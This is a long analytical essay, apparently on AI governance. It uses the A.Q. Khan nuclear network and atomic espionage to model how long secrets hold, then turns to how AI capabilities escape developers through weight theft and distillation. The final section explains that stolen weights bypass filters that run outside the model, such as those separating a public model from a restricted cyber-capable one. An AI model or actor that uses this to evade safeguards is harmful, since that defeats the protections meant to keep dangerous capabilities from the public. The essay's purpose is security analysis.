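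Khan was fairly open about the business. In the late 1980s his laboratory began to publish papers on centrifuges with details that Western governments classified. The stated aim of one was to "pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy". In 1999 the Pakistani government advertised its procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges, according to Laufer. At an arms fair in Karachi the next year, a reporter from Jane's, a British defence publisher, picked up a brochure headed "nuclear-related products" from the laboratory's stand. The staff said the government had approved everything on offer for export. Pakistani intelligence later denied that the brochure was genuine.

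### Iran

Iran was probably the network's first major customer. In 1987 it received an offer of complete centrifuges, parts, drawings and equipment for casting uranium metal, a step in making a weapon. Laufer gives the reported price as tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Iran later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had bought only centrifuge designs and samples. But Iran also had a document on shaping uranium metal for warheads. According to Dawn, Iran said it had never asked for the document and had found it among other papers it had bought.

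The network made a second round of sales in the mid-1990s. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Khan had asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. An Iranian brought about $3 million in cash to Dubai in two briefcases, which went to an apartment that Khan used on his visits. Around this time Iran received parts for about 500 P-1 centrifuges and drawings of the P-2. Iran was unhappy with the goods. Some machines were defective, and Iran had paid full price for equipment that Pakistan was throwing out.

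The transactions also included advice. Iran listed 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and some meetings covered technical problems.

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the location of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors who visited in 2003 found a nearly complete cascade of 164 centrifuges. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* put Iran's total at about 920 centrifuges in early 2004. Iran had taken 16 years from its first purchase to nearly finish one small cascade, while Khan's team had taken less than two and a half years to enrich its first uranium.

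Iran made less progress with the P-2. It said it could not make the steel rotors, had tried another material without success, and in 2003 had sent all the equipment to a company called Pars Trash. The IAEA doubted this story.

The used machines also carried evidence of their origin. Traces of highly enriched uranium on them suggested that Iran had been making it. To show that it had not, Iran pointed to Pakistan as the source. The equipment also still had its suppliers' markings.

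It is hard to say how much Khan's help mattered. Albright and Hinderstein judge in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without him. *AQ Khan Redux*, a 2023 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that other researchers doubt a determined country needs such a supplier. Iran has since developed at least ten centrifuge models that Khan cannot have supplied, but all of this work began from his drawings and samples.

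### North Korea and the offers that others refused

Much less is known about North Korea, which has denied buying enrichment technology from Khan. Khan reportedly admitted in a written statement to the Pakistani government that he had supplied discarded centrifuges, drawings, technical data and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. RUSI says North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000. One American intelligence source claimed that North Korea had ordered parts for some 2,000 centrifuges.

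North Korea may have paid for the designs with missiles. Khan reportedly made up to 13 trips there during the 1990s, and Pakistan acquired North Korean No-dong missiles in the same years, when it was short of foreign currency. General Pervez Musharraf, who ruled Pakistan from 1999, denied any barter and said Pakistan had paid for the missiles with money. The analyst Christopher Clary also doubts the missile theory, because Pakistan already had better Chinese missile technology by 1997. He thinks Pakistan more likely wanted North Korea's knowledge of extracting plutonium.

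North Korea also bought equipment for itself. In April 2003 German authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal that was carrying tubes suitable for centrifuge casings. In 2010, roughly a decade after Khan's delivery, former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker visited a modern North Korean plant that seemed to have about 2,000 centrifuges running. North Korea may well have reached this point earlier, since Hecker saw only what his hosts chose to show him.

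Several governments turned Khan down. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man claiming to represent him offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a sting, because Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample first. They later told inspectors that they never received one, and the Gulf War began three months after the offer. Pakistan and Khan denied making the offer, and the IAEA never established whether the Iraqi memo describing it was authentic.

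Egypt and Syria reportedly declined offers too, though investigators could not confirm this. Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, including Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda was based until 2001. Investigators therefore worried that he or his associates had offered to help terrorists. The trip is grounds for suspicion but does not show that he made such an offer.

### Libya orders a whole plant

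Libya bought far more than the other customers and got very little use out of it. At first it told the IAEA that its dealings with the network had started in the mid-1990s. Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* explains that Libya revised this account after members of the network contradicted it. The fuller chronology comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008):

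| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1984 | Khan offers centrifuge technology. Libya declines because it lacks the people and industry |
| 1989 to 1991 | Libya agrees to buy P-1 technology and receives some documents and parts |
| 1992 | A United Nations embargo halts the deal |
| 1995 | Libya renews contact with the network |
| 1997 | Twenty assembled P-1s arrive, with parts for 200 more |
| September 2000 | Two P-2s arrive, and Libya then orders 5,000, later raised to 10,000 |
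| October 2000 | By now Libya has successfully tested a single P-1 |
| April 2002 | Libya moves its unfinished P-1 cascades for security reasons |
| December 2002 | P-2 parts start to arrive in large quantities |
| December 2003 | Libya renounces nuclear weapons |

The network kept much of the equipment from the failed deal in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and took some home.

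For the much larger order of 10,000 P-2s, the network had to find or make about a million parts, because each machine has about 100 different ones. The finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year. The network also promised the piping and electrical systems, 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride (about two arrived), and a factory called Workshop 1001 where Libya could make its own spare parts.

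Pakistan's surplus could not fill such an order, and in March 2001 Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory. So the network had the parts made elsewhere. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets. Tradefin, a South African company, built the system that would feed gas into the centrifuges and draw it off. In August 2004 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* still listed a consignment of such equipment that had never reached Libya. The next month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, police raided a factory outside Johannesburg and found a two-storey steel processing system already packed in 11 freight containers.

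### The Malaysian factory and the BBC China

The best-known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in Shah Alam, Malaysia. It had about 30 permanent staff and made non-rotating aluminium parts. Tahir told the company the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. He sent Urs Tinner, Friedrich's son, to supervise the work. Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished and deleted the files from the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk with him.

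The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. American officials reportedly doubted this, and the case was politically awkward because the prime minister's son owned SCOPE's parent company. But it is plausible that the staff, at least, did not know. When the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's own nuclear experts, the experts could not say for certain that they were for a centrifuge.

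Published figures for the contract are inconsistent. Laufer, like Breivik and Toft, gives 13 million dollars for 25,000 parts. The police give 13 million Malaysian ringgit, which was only about 3.4 million dollars, so someone probably mixed up the currencies. The number of parts is also doubtful. SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, and the police list of parts later taken from one ship alone adds up to more than 25,000, so the factory probably made many more.

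That ship was the German-owned BBC China, sailing from Dubai to Libya. On 4 October 2003 it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and American military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse.

The officials missed some of the cargo. Another container of P-2 parts arrived in Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves. The ship was also carrying parts from Turkey that nobody stopped. Tahir said two weeks after the seizure he arranged a further shipment of electrical equipment, which reached Libya without trouble.

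The seizure still had a large effect. Britain and the United States were already pressing Libya to give up its weapons, and the seizure let them show its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, how much they knew. Libya announced on 19 December that it was abandoning the programme.

By then Libya had no working plant. Although the first P-1s had come ready assembled, its engineers had taken about three years to run one successfully, and they never finished a cascade. One of the two sample P-2s was unfit for use with uranium gas, and the parts for the others included no rotating components. Tradefin had tried to make the steel rotors and failed. When inspectors saw the P-2 equipment in January 2004, it was still in unopened boxes, according to an earlier IAEA report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004).

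Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have completed the plant in another four or five years. This seems optimistic, because the network would have had to find someone to make 10,000 sets of rotors, and Libyan engineers, who had received no practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges, would have had to manage thousands of machines much better than they had managed a few.

George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, recalled in his memoirs that the agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When the agency put this figure to the Libyans, they said they had thought the price was $200 million.

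### The weapon design and its copies

In late 2001 or early 2002, the network gave Libya documents on how to build a nuclear weapon. Libya reportedly handed them to inspectors in two white plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. The design appears to be for an implosion warhead that China tested in 1966. China had apparently passed it to Pakistan in the early 1980s, and the papers included dated notes in English from lectures by Chinese experts. The note-takers seem to have worked for A.Q. Khan, because they made fun of Munir Khan, who ran the rival Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. One of them reportedly wrote that "Munir's bomb would be bigger".

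The drawings covered nearly all of the weapon, but Libya would have had to obtain or develop the rest. Libya said it had not even checked whether the papers were credible. The IAEA called this surprising, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment, but its inspectors found no sign of weapons work. Libya also said it had never received the design in electronic form, which the agency conceded was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove.

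The network had weapon designs in electronic form. Files that Swiss investigators seized from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco included digital plans for an advanced weapon believed to be Pakistani. Crail writes in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the network may have shared this design with Iran, North Korea or others. A senior diplomat said the IAEA had known since 2005 that the network was offering a sophisticated design electronically.

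The Swiss government's attempt to destroy the Tinner files shows how hard it is to account for every copy. In July 2006, the American attorney general told the Swiss justice ministry that the files contained weapon plans. The United States suggested giving them to a country that was allowed to have nuclear weapons, on terms that would let Swiss prosecutors consult them. Instead, in November 2007, the government ordered that everything seized from the Tinner family be destroyed. The Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, said the plans might otherwise reach terrorists or an unauthorised state, Swissinfo reported. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, concluded in *Affaire Tinner* (2009) that the order was disproportionate.

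Officials spent weeks collecting the files from different agencies and had destroyed them by early 2008. That December a prosecutor came across another set in his own office's archive. In 2006 the police had copied their report and its 39 binders of attachments, which included the weapon plans, and everyone had forgotten about the copy. According to the *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) of the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte, the Swiss parliament's oversight committees, copies sent to the courts during appeals had also escaped destruction.

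In this search, the Swiss government knew which offices had handled the files and could order their staff to hand them over. Investigators of the Khan network had to search in many countries for files that people were hiding. Several members had held weapon documents, and some had probably destroyed their records before anyone could trace what they had sent to whom. Police can seize a disk without learning whether its owner has already copied it. By contrast, they could count the centrifuge parts seized from the BBC China, and those parts could no longer go to another customer.

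An IAEA official told The Independent that "the genie is out of the bottle". He said the electronic design was incomplete but would be very useful to anyone with a bomb project. Outside experts pointed out that building the weapon would still take the resources of a state.

### Why the intelligence services waited

American agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s. By the early 1990s they suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran, and by the end of the decade they had signs that it was helping North Korea. Ernst Piffl, a businessman who supplied Pakistan with centrifuge parts, revealed at his trial in 1998 that he had begun cooperating with German intelligence. Khan kept placing orders with Piffl's firm until 2001.

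By 2000 the Americans had at least partly penetrated the network. Swissinfo reports that the Tinners are believed to have worked undercover for the United States. If so, the CIA may have had a source running the machines at the Malaysian factory, which would explain how officials at Taranto knew which containers to unload.

The services waited partly because they wanted to learn who else was involved and because an early arrest could have exposed their sources. The United States also often had other priorities in Pakistan, as it did during the Soviet war in Afghanistan. When American officials raised Khan's activities, Pakistan denied everything, and the officials could not or would not show enough evidence to change its answer. Pakistan also feared that a crackdown would disrupt its own weapons programme.

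While the Americans waited to act on what their sources inside the network told them, Libya received the weapon design and most of its P-2 parts, and North Korea may have received its centrifuges. But if the Americans had arrested a few middlemen in 2000, they might never have learned about the workshops or the size of Libya's order. Even in 2003, they missed a container on a ship they were searching.

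Events in Iran would probably have exposed Khan anyway. In September 2003, before the seizure, the IAEA's governing board had asked all countries to help explain where Iran's centrifuges came from, and everyone understood that it meant Pakistan. Early in 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell warned Musharraf that the United States would soon go public. On 4 February Khan confessed on Pakistani television, saying he had acted without government authority. Musharraf pardoned him within a day but kept him under house arrest.

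### What happened to the others

Few members of the network went to prison for long. By early 2007 prosecutors in eight countries had charged about 15 people, and the sentences ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Rainer Vollmerich, a German who had falsified papers on where goods were going, received the longest sentence. In South Africa, Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted knowing that his equipment was for an enrichment plant. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him, and his testimony led to other arrests. British investigators closed their inquiry into Peter Griffin, an engineer Tahir had named, without charging him. Griffin denied taking part in the sales to other countries and won damages from a newspaper.

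Malaysia detained Tahir in 2004 without publishing any charges. Breivik and Toft believed that he had been free since 2005, but the Taipei Times (2008) reported that Malaysian officials were only then recommending his release. The Swiss government weakened the case against the Tinners by destroying much of the evidence.

Prosecutors often lacked information that other countries had. The United States was reluctant to share intelligence with the IAEA, which it thought was prone to leaks, and did not answer a Swiss request for help with the Tinner case. Pakistan questioned up to 25 people from Khan's laboratory and prosecuted none.

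### How much the Pakistani state knew

The Pakistani government has always said that Khan acted alone, for money. Musharraf argued that most of what Khan sold was knowledge, which nobody could have detected leaving Pakistan, and that the United States gave him no proof until the autumn of 2003. Khan had unusual freedom. He could spend without limit and use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect his goods. He owned several luxury estates in Pakistan, a villa in Iran and a hotel in Mali, far more than his salary could have paid for.

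But the same facts can be used against the government. The army guarded the laboratory closely, and Khan exported whole machines as well as knowledge. Most specialists think military or civilian officials must have helped him with transport.

The testimony about Iran points to General Mirza Aslam Beg, who commanded Pakistan's army from 1988 to 1991. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said Beg had told him in 1990 that without enough American support, Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran. Robert Oakley, the American ambassador, recalled Beg telling him in 1991 about an understanding with Iran that involved oil and conventional weapons. Beg called Rowen's story a lie but later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges.

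Benazir Bhutto, prime minister at the time, said she had forbidden nuclear exports and that the military must have known about them. Beg had refused to let her into the laboratory. Khan gave conflicting accounts, saying both that two people close to Bhutto had pressed him to sell to Iran and that army officers had approved the transfers. Bhutto, Beg and Khan all had reasons to blame someone else. Rowen and Oakley had less to gain and described similar conversations, so Beg probably at least considered such a deal.

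According to Albright and Hinderstein, the Pakistani government is more likely to have known about the network's dealings with North Korea than about those with any other customer. Khan's laboratory was developing a missile with North Korean help, and military staff travelled there with him. Khan said that two army chiefs had known of the nuclear transfers. One of them, General Jehangir Karamat, denied it.

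The case for official involvement is weakest for Libya. The network made most of the P-2 parts outside Pakistan, and much of the work was done after Khan lost control of his laboratory. But the earlier P-1s came from Pakistan, and some of the later centrifuges reportedly left on direct flights. An official might have allowed those flights without knowing that Libya was buying an entire plant.

Pakistan refused to let American or IAEA investigators interview Khan, who died in 2021. They could only submit written questions, some of which reportedly went unanswered. In 2006 his daughter Dina confirmed that relatives abroad had his written account, which they would release only if he was killed or disappeared.

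## How long the nuclear secrets held and what set the time

Pakistan, Iran and Libya all worked from URENCO's designs, with very different results. Pakistan enriched its first uranium within two and a half years of Khan's return, Iran took almost two decades to run a small cascade, and Libya never ran one. Similarly, British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the American bomb design at least as well as the Soviets did, but Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union.

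### The cases side by side

The table gives the time from the holder's first success to each recipient's, although strictly, containment of each capability ended with its first recipient. Ord gives the dates for Britain, France and China.

| Capability | First holder | How the recipient learned of it | Working copy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Spies, who had the implosion design by June 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
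| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Wartime partnership, then its own work | Britain, 1952 | 7 years |
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Mostly its own work | France, 1960 | 15 years |
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet help, then its own work | China, 1964 | 19 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Mostly its own work; Fuchs had passed on an earlier design that failed | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
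| Zippe's centrifuge | Soviet Union, by 1956 | Zippe left the country and rebuilt it | United States, by 1960 | About 4 years or more |
| URENCO's centrifuges | URENCO, by 1974 | Khan copied the designs in 1974 and 1975 | Pakistan, April 1978 | At least 3½ years |

The four shortest times are all about three or four years, but they measure different things. The Soviet times run until a test explosion, while the Pakistani time for URENCO's secrets runs until a few machines enriched a little uranium. If it ran until Khan's plant was fully operational in 1984, the Pakistani time would be about ten years.

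Britain, France and China come closest to a baseline for countries that built the bomb without spies, but all three had help. Dennis points out that Britain and the Soviet Union both learned from Klaus Fuchs, Britain from him in person and the Soviet Union from his papers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then cut Britain off from American work. The British tried to copy the Trinity bomb, but they worried that it might arm itself and ended up with a somewhat different design. This took them longer than the whole Manhattan Project.

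Several French scientists had worked on the wartime project in Canada. Soviet specialists helped China in the late 1950s, until Moscow withdrew them in 1960. All three countries could also read the Smyth Report. France and China did not set out to build a weapon until the mid-1950s, so the 15 and 19 years they took partly reflect a lack of interest. Once China had started, it moved quickly, going from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in three years, while France took eight.

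The difference between the Soviet four years and the British seven is a poor measure of the time that spying saved. Stalin could direct labour and materials to his project in a way that no British government could, and Britain had people who had helped to build the original bomb.

### A simple model

Containment can end in two ways. Someone steals the secret and then builds the capability, or someone reaches the same capability without stolen material. Whichever happens first sets the time:

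*containment time = the smaller of (time to theft + time to build with stolen help) and (time to independent discovery)*

Fuchs gave the Soviets the implosion design a month before the Trinity test, so the time to theft, counted from that test, was slightly less than zero. The Soviets then took about 50 months to build the bomb. Holloway estimates that they would have needed six or seven years without the spies. Theft was therefore the shorter route, and it set the length of the American monopoly at four years, all of it building time. A later theft would barely change this result. Ord dates Fuchs's most detailed report to October 1945, which would make the time to theft three months and the time to build nearly four years. If Gordin is right that espionage saved no time, the two routes were equally long and the theft did not affect the date of the Soviet bomb.

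According to this model, if better security had delayed the theft by a year, the monopoly would have lasted a year longer. This probably overstates the effect of security. The model assumes that building began only after the theft, but Soviet engineers were looking for uranium and planning reactors before they had the implosion design. A more accurate model would split the building time into making the fuel and finishing the design, which went on side by side, and count only the slower one. Making the fuel was slower, so delaying the theft until 1947 might have delayed the Soviet test very little.

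The time to independent discovery is the hardest part to estimate, because it varied enormously even among good physicists working on the same problems. Ord's history has several examples:

- Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet. Only one other person is known to have had the idea in the next five years. After the news of fission came out in January 1939, three more physicists or teams had it within about a week of one another.
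- American physicists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should be usable in a bomb. German physicists did so in July and the British early in 1941. Soviet physicists learned it from spies in 1943.
- Szilard found the best layout for a reactor in July 1939. The Germans first tried it in February 1945.

The chain reaction was easy to find once fission was public. Someone who keeps one idea secret while others publish everything leading up to it will not be the only one to have it for long. The reactor layout was no harder to understand, but a team that had settled on an inferior layout could keep using it for years.

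These are times to reach an idea. A working bomb took much longer, and it is the working bomb that ends containment.

### The chance that somebody leaks

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British projects between two months and two years after the breakthrough. The British MAUD report was finished in July 1941, and a summary reached Moscow that September, at the fast end of this range. The idea of a plutonium bomb took nearly three years to reach Moscow, longer than Ord's range, but for much of that time the Soviet Union had hardly any bomb project that could use the information.

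A simple formula shows how the risk grows with the number of people who know a secret. Suppose that *N* people have access and that each leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a given person keeps quiet is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 0.001, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent for 100 people, 26 per cent for 300 and 63 per cent for 1,000.

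Nobody knows the value of *p*. If three of about 300 people with access to the most important atomic secrets spied, *p* would be one in a hundred, and the chance of at least one leak would have been about 95 per cent. This estimate of *p* is biased upwards because it comes from a project famous for having leaked. But even a much lower figure would be worrying, because keeping the risk below 10 per cent with 300 people would require *p* to be less than about one in 2,800, and it is hard to see how vetting could establish that.

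The formula is correct only if people leak independently, but the atomic spies often did not. They recruited relatives and friends, as Julius Rosenberg did with his brother-in-law, David Greenglass. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that Fuchs's sister helped him reach his courier. Theodore Hall had help from a college friend, Saville Sax.

An insider who recruits colleagues increases the number of later leaks but doesn't make the first one more likely, since someone still has to go first. An outside recruiter makes the first leak more likely too. Greenglass, for example, might never have spied if Rosenberg, his brother-in-law, hadn't recruited him.

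People can also leak together because they share a background. Ord cites an estimate that about 150 people at Cambridge University belonged to communist cells in the 1930s, and someone from that group was far more likely to spy for Moscow than the average employee. Suppose that 1,000 people belong to 200 circles of five, and that each circle has a one-in-a-thousand chance of all its members leaking together. The average number of leakers is the same as if each person had that chance independently, but the chance of any leak falls from 63 to 18 per cent. Leaks are rarer but worse, because each involves five people. A project with this risk may go for years without a leak, and its managers may wrongly conclude that their vetting works.

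### Tacit knowledge

In both the Soviet and Pakistani cases, the recipient spent most of the time building after the theft. One possible reason is the need for tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise.

Their longer study, a chapter of Mackenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with how badly the founders of Los Alamos underestimated the work. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, that autumn, allowed for six theorists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, which the physicists had expected to be simple.

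Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the country had only about 50 good designers. Even with the world's fastest computers, they considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion's yield came within 25 per cent of it. One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but gave up.

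Dennis also cites the Livermore laboratory in California, which the United States founded in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. These failures are good evidence that documents alone are not enough to build a working weapon, although Livermore made the task harder by trying unfamiliar designs and materials.

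Mackenzie and Spinardi concede three limits to their argument. Later countries know from earlier programmes how hard the task is, they can get some of the skills from civilian nuclear power or other military work, and they might take a simpler route to a crude weapon. The Soviet case raises a further difficulty, because if plutonium set the date of the test, the skills that mattered most belonged to the people running mines, reactors and chemical plants rather than to the bomb's designers.

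A lack of tacit knowledge also becomes less of an obstacle as a technology matures. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but will not usually stop it.

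### Management and industry

Another explanation, associated with the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, is that some recipients organised the work badly. The American project shows how much organisation can matter. The MAUD report reached Washington at about the same time as its summary reached Moscow. Lyman Briggs, who headed the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of the results only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British project, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. In the three years after General Groves took charge in September 1942, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb as it had in the previous three.

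The countries that obtained URENCO's designs differed widely in how quickly they put them to use. Wood and colleagues (Physics Today, 2008) date the start of Iraq's secret centrifuge programme to the summer of 1987. The programme made no progress until several disaffected German engineers joined. The Iraqis then built and tested a modified URENCO machine just before the Gulf War of January 1991. Iran received its first drawings and parts in 1987 too, but did not test a complete cascade until April 2006. Libya left its best equipment in boxes, despite having almost unlimited money.

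Iraq's experience supports the argument about tacit knowledge, since the Germans brought skill as well as blueprints. Libya's experience fits the explanation of bad management better. But the two explanations overlap, because a competent manager finds out which skills are missing and hires people who have them. In Pakistan, Khan was both the manager and the expert.

The remaining explanation, the time needed to build an industry, fits the 1940s best. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union had to build an equivalent in a country ruined by war.

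Centrifuges later made the industrial obstacle much smaller. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The wartime enrichment effort used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year. In 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as 20 million dollars.

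### Countries that built centrifuges without stealing them

Stolen designs and hired experts do not seem to have been essential to building centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment. Discussing the same study in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of the 20 states that had built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

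National Security Archive documents show that the German and Dutch centrifuge programmes were unclassified at first, and that Brazil had bought several machines before American officials began to worry about leaks.

Kemp's evidence seriously weakens the view that tacit knowledge can keep a technology contained, because engineers in many countries evidently acquired the skills by themselves. The evidence is weaker for poor countries. The countries that developed centrifuges independently included Italy and Sweden, and Kemp inferred the claim about nearly all states from how few people and how little equipment such programmes needed. Even with a working centrifuge, a country still has to get a whole plant working, as Pakistan found.

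In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme remained difficult, and he thought that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had failed at this because of their own institutions. He therefore largely agrees with the management explanation.

If Kemp's dates are right, independent discovery was becoming quicker just as Khan was copying the designs. The theft probably saved Pakistan some years but would have saved much less time a decade later. Pakistan would eventually have had centrifuges without it.

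Western experts were slow to notice this change. At a Wilson Center event, the analyst Jeffrey Lewis said that until the mid-1990s most of them thought centrifuges were too complex for developing countries. Yet Union Carbide had told the American government in 1960 that a developing country could secretly build a small plant. Kemp found that secret American and British studies supported his conclusion. Like Groves in 1945, these experts overestimated how long the holders could keep the technology to themselves.

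### Why only nine states have the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. That is surprisingly few if centrifuges are this easy to build, and many experts of the 1940s would have been pleased with that number 80 years later. Secrecy, control of materials, treaties or a lack of demand could have limited the spread.

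Secrecy about basic design explains little of the delay, because it ended long ago. Mackenzie and Spinardi mention a 1946 report that a high-school physics teacher had worked out the size of an atomic bomb from the Smyth Report. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The suit failed, and it drew attention to the author's guesses and appeared to confirm some of them. By the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book covered the subject in detail. Secrecy may still protect the finer points of advanced weapons.

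Control of materials has done more than secrecy to limit the spread of the bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi call control over fissile material the most prominent barrier. Kemp accepts that export controls slow countries down by making them develop parts themselves, and that they restrict access to better centrifuges and to other ways of making fissile material. But he thinks a determined state can get round them. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) quotes a 2012 article by Kemp as saying that at least 20 countries have built or acquired centrifuge technology. Even if all nine nuclear states are among them, at least 11 others have a way to make fissile material but no bomb, and neither secrecy nor a shortage of materials can explain why.

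Some of these countries are bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Every member except the five established nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Jenkins counted only nine members known or suspected to have secretly broken the rules, and wrote in 2014 that all but Iraq and Syria had given up or been persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. This is a little too favourable, because North Korea was also a member until it withdrew in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

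Because any member can leave the treaty, it depends on most of them being content to stay. Kemp thinks most countries capable of building a bomb are satisfied with knowing they could do so if they had to. They value their ties with the United States and other countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and few face a threat serious enough to risk those ties. Jenkins adds that members do not want an arms race with their neighbours, and that a latecomer might be attacked before it finished its bomb.

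The countries with centrifuges but no bomb seem to lack one mainly because they do not want it, and the treaty reinforces that. For most other countries the causes are impossible to separate, because a government that has never wanted a bomb has never tested the controls. The total of nine nuclear states is therefore poor evidence of how long a secret can last against someone who badly wants it, and Pakistan and North Korea, which did want the bomb, both got it.

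### Secrets that held

Historians study secrets that got out, since failed recruitments and techniques that no rival heard of leave few papers. The known cases therefore probably make secrets look harder to keep than they are. But some thefts also stay hidden for decades. Russia did not acknowledge George Koval until after his death in 2006, and Klehr and Haynes identified Seborer only in 2019. Before these disclosures, a count of the secrets the Manhattan Project kept would have wrongly included what the two men took.

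Even when a rival failed to learn a secret, it may be unclear whether secrecy was the reason. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they depended on heavy water from Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged that supply, and the Germans never achieved a chain reaction. However, Soviet physicists had published the correct result in 1940, in the American journal *Physical Review*, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

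## How AI capabilities can leave the company that guards them

The Manhattan Project lost its bomb design through a handful of trusted scientists, and URENCO lost its centrifuge designs through a contractor's employee. An AI company can lose a capability in similar ways. Someone can steal a finished model's weights, learn the algorithmic insights behind it, or hire the people who built it. Because AI companies sell access to their models, a rival can also distil a model by training its own on the outputs.

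### Theft of weights

A thief with a model's weights gets almost everything the developer paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) described the weights as the product of all the compute, data and algorithmic work that goes into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen model, the thief also needs its architecture (its structure before training) and enough compute to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and someone who has the weights may be able to infer it. In 2024, running a model already cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

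A government that wanted to run thousands of copies of a stolen model at once, rather than answer one user, would still need large data centres. The model would not improve after the theft unless the government had engineers who could develop it further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so those engineers would have something to start from.

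A thief also escapes any safeguards that run outside the model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public but offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, because the company's tests found a large advance in the model's ability to attack computer systems. According to a blog post about the company's disclosures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two models have identical weights, and Fable 5 comes with broader filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

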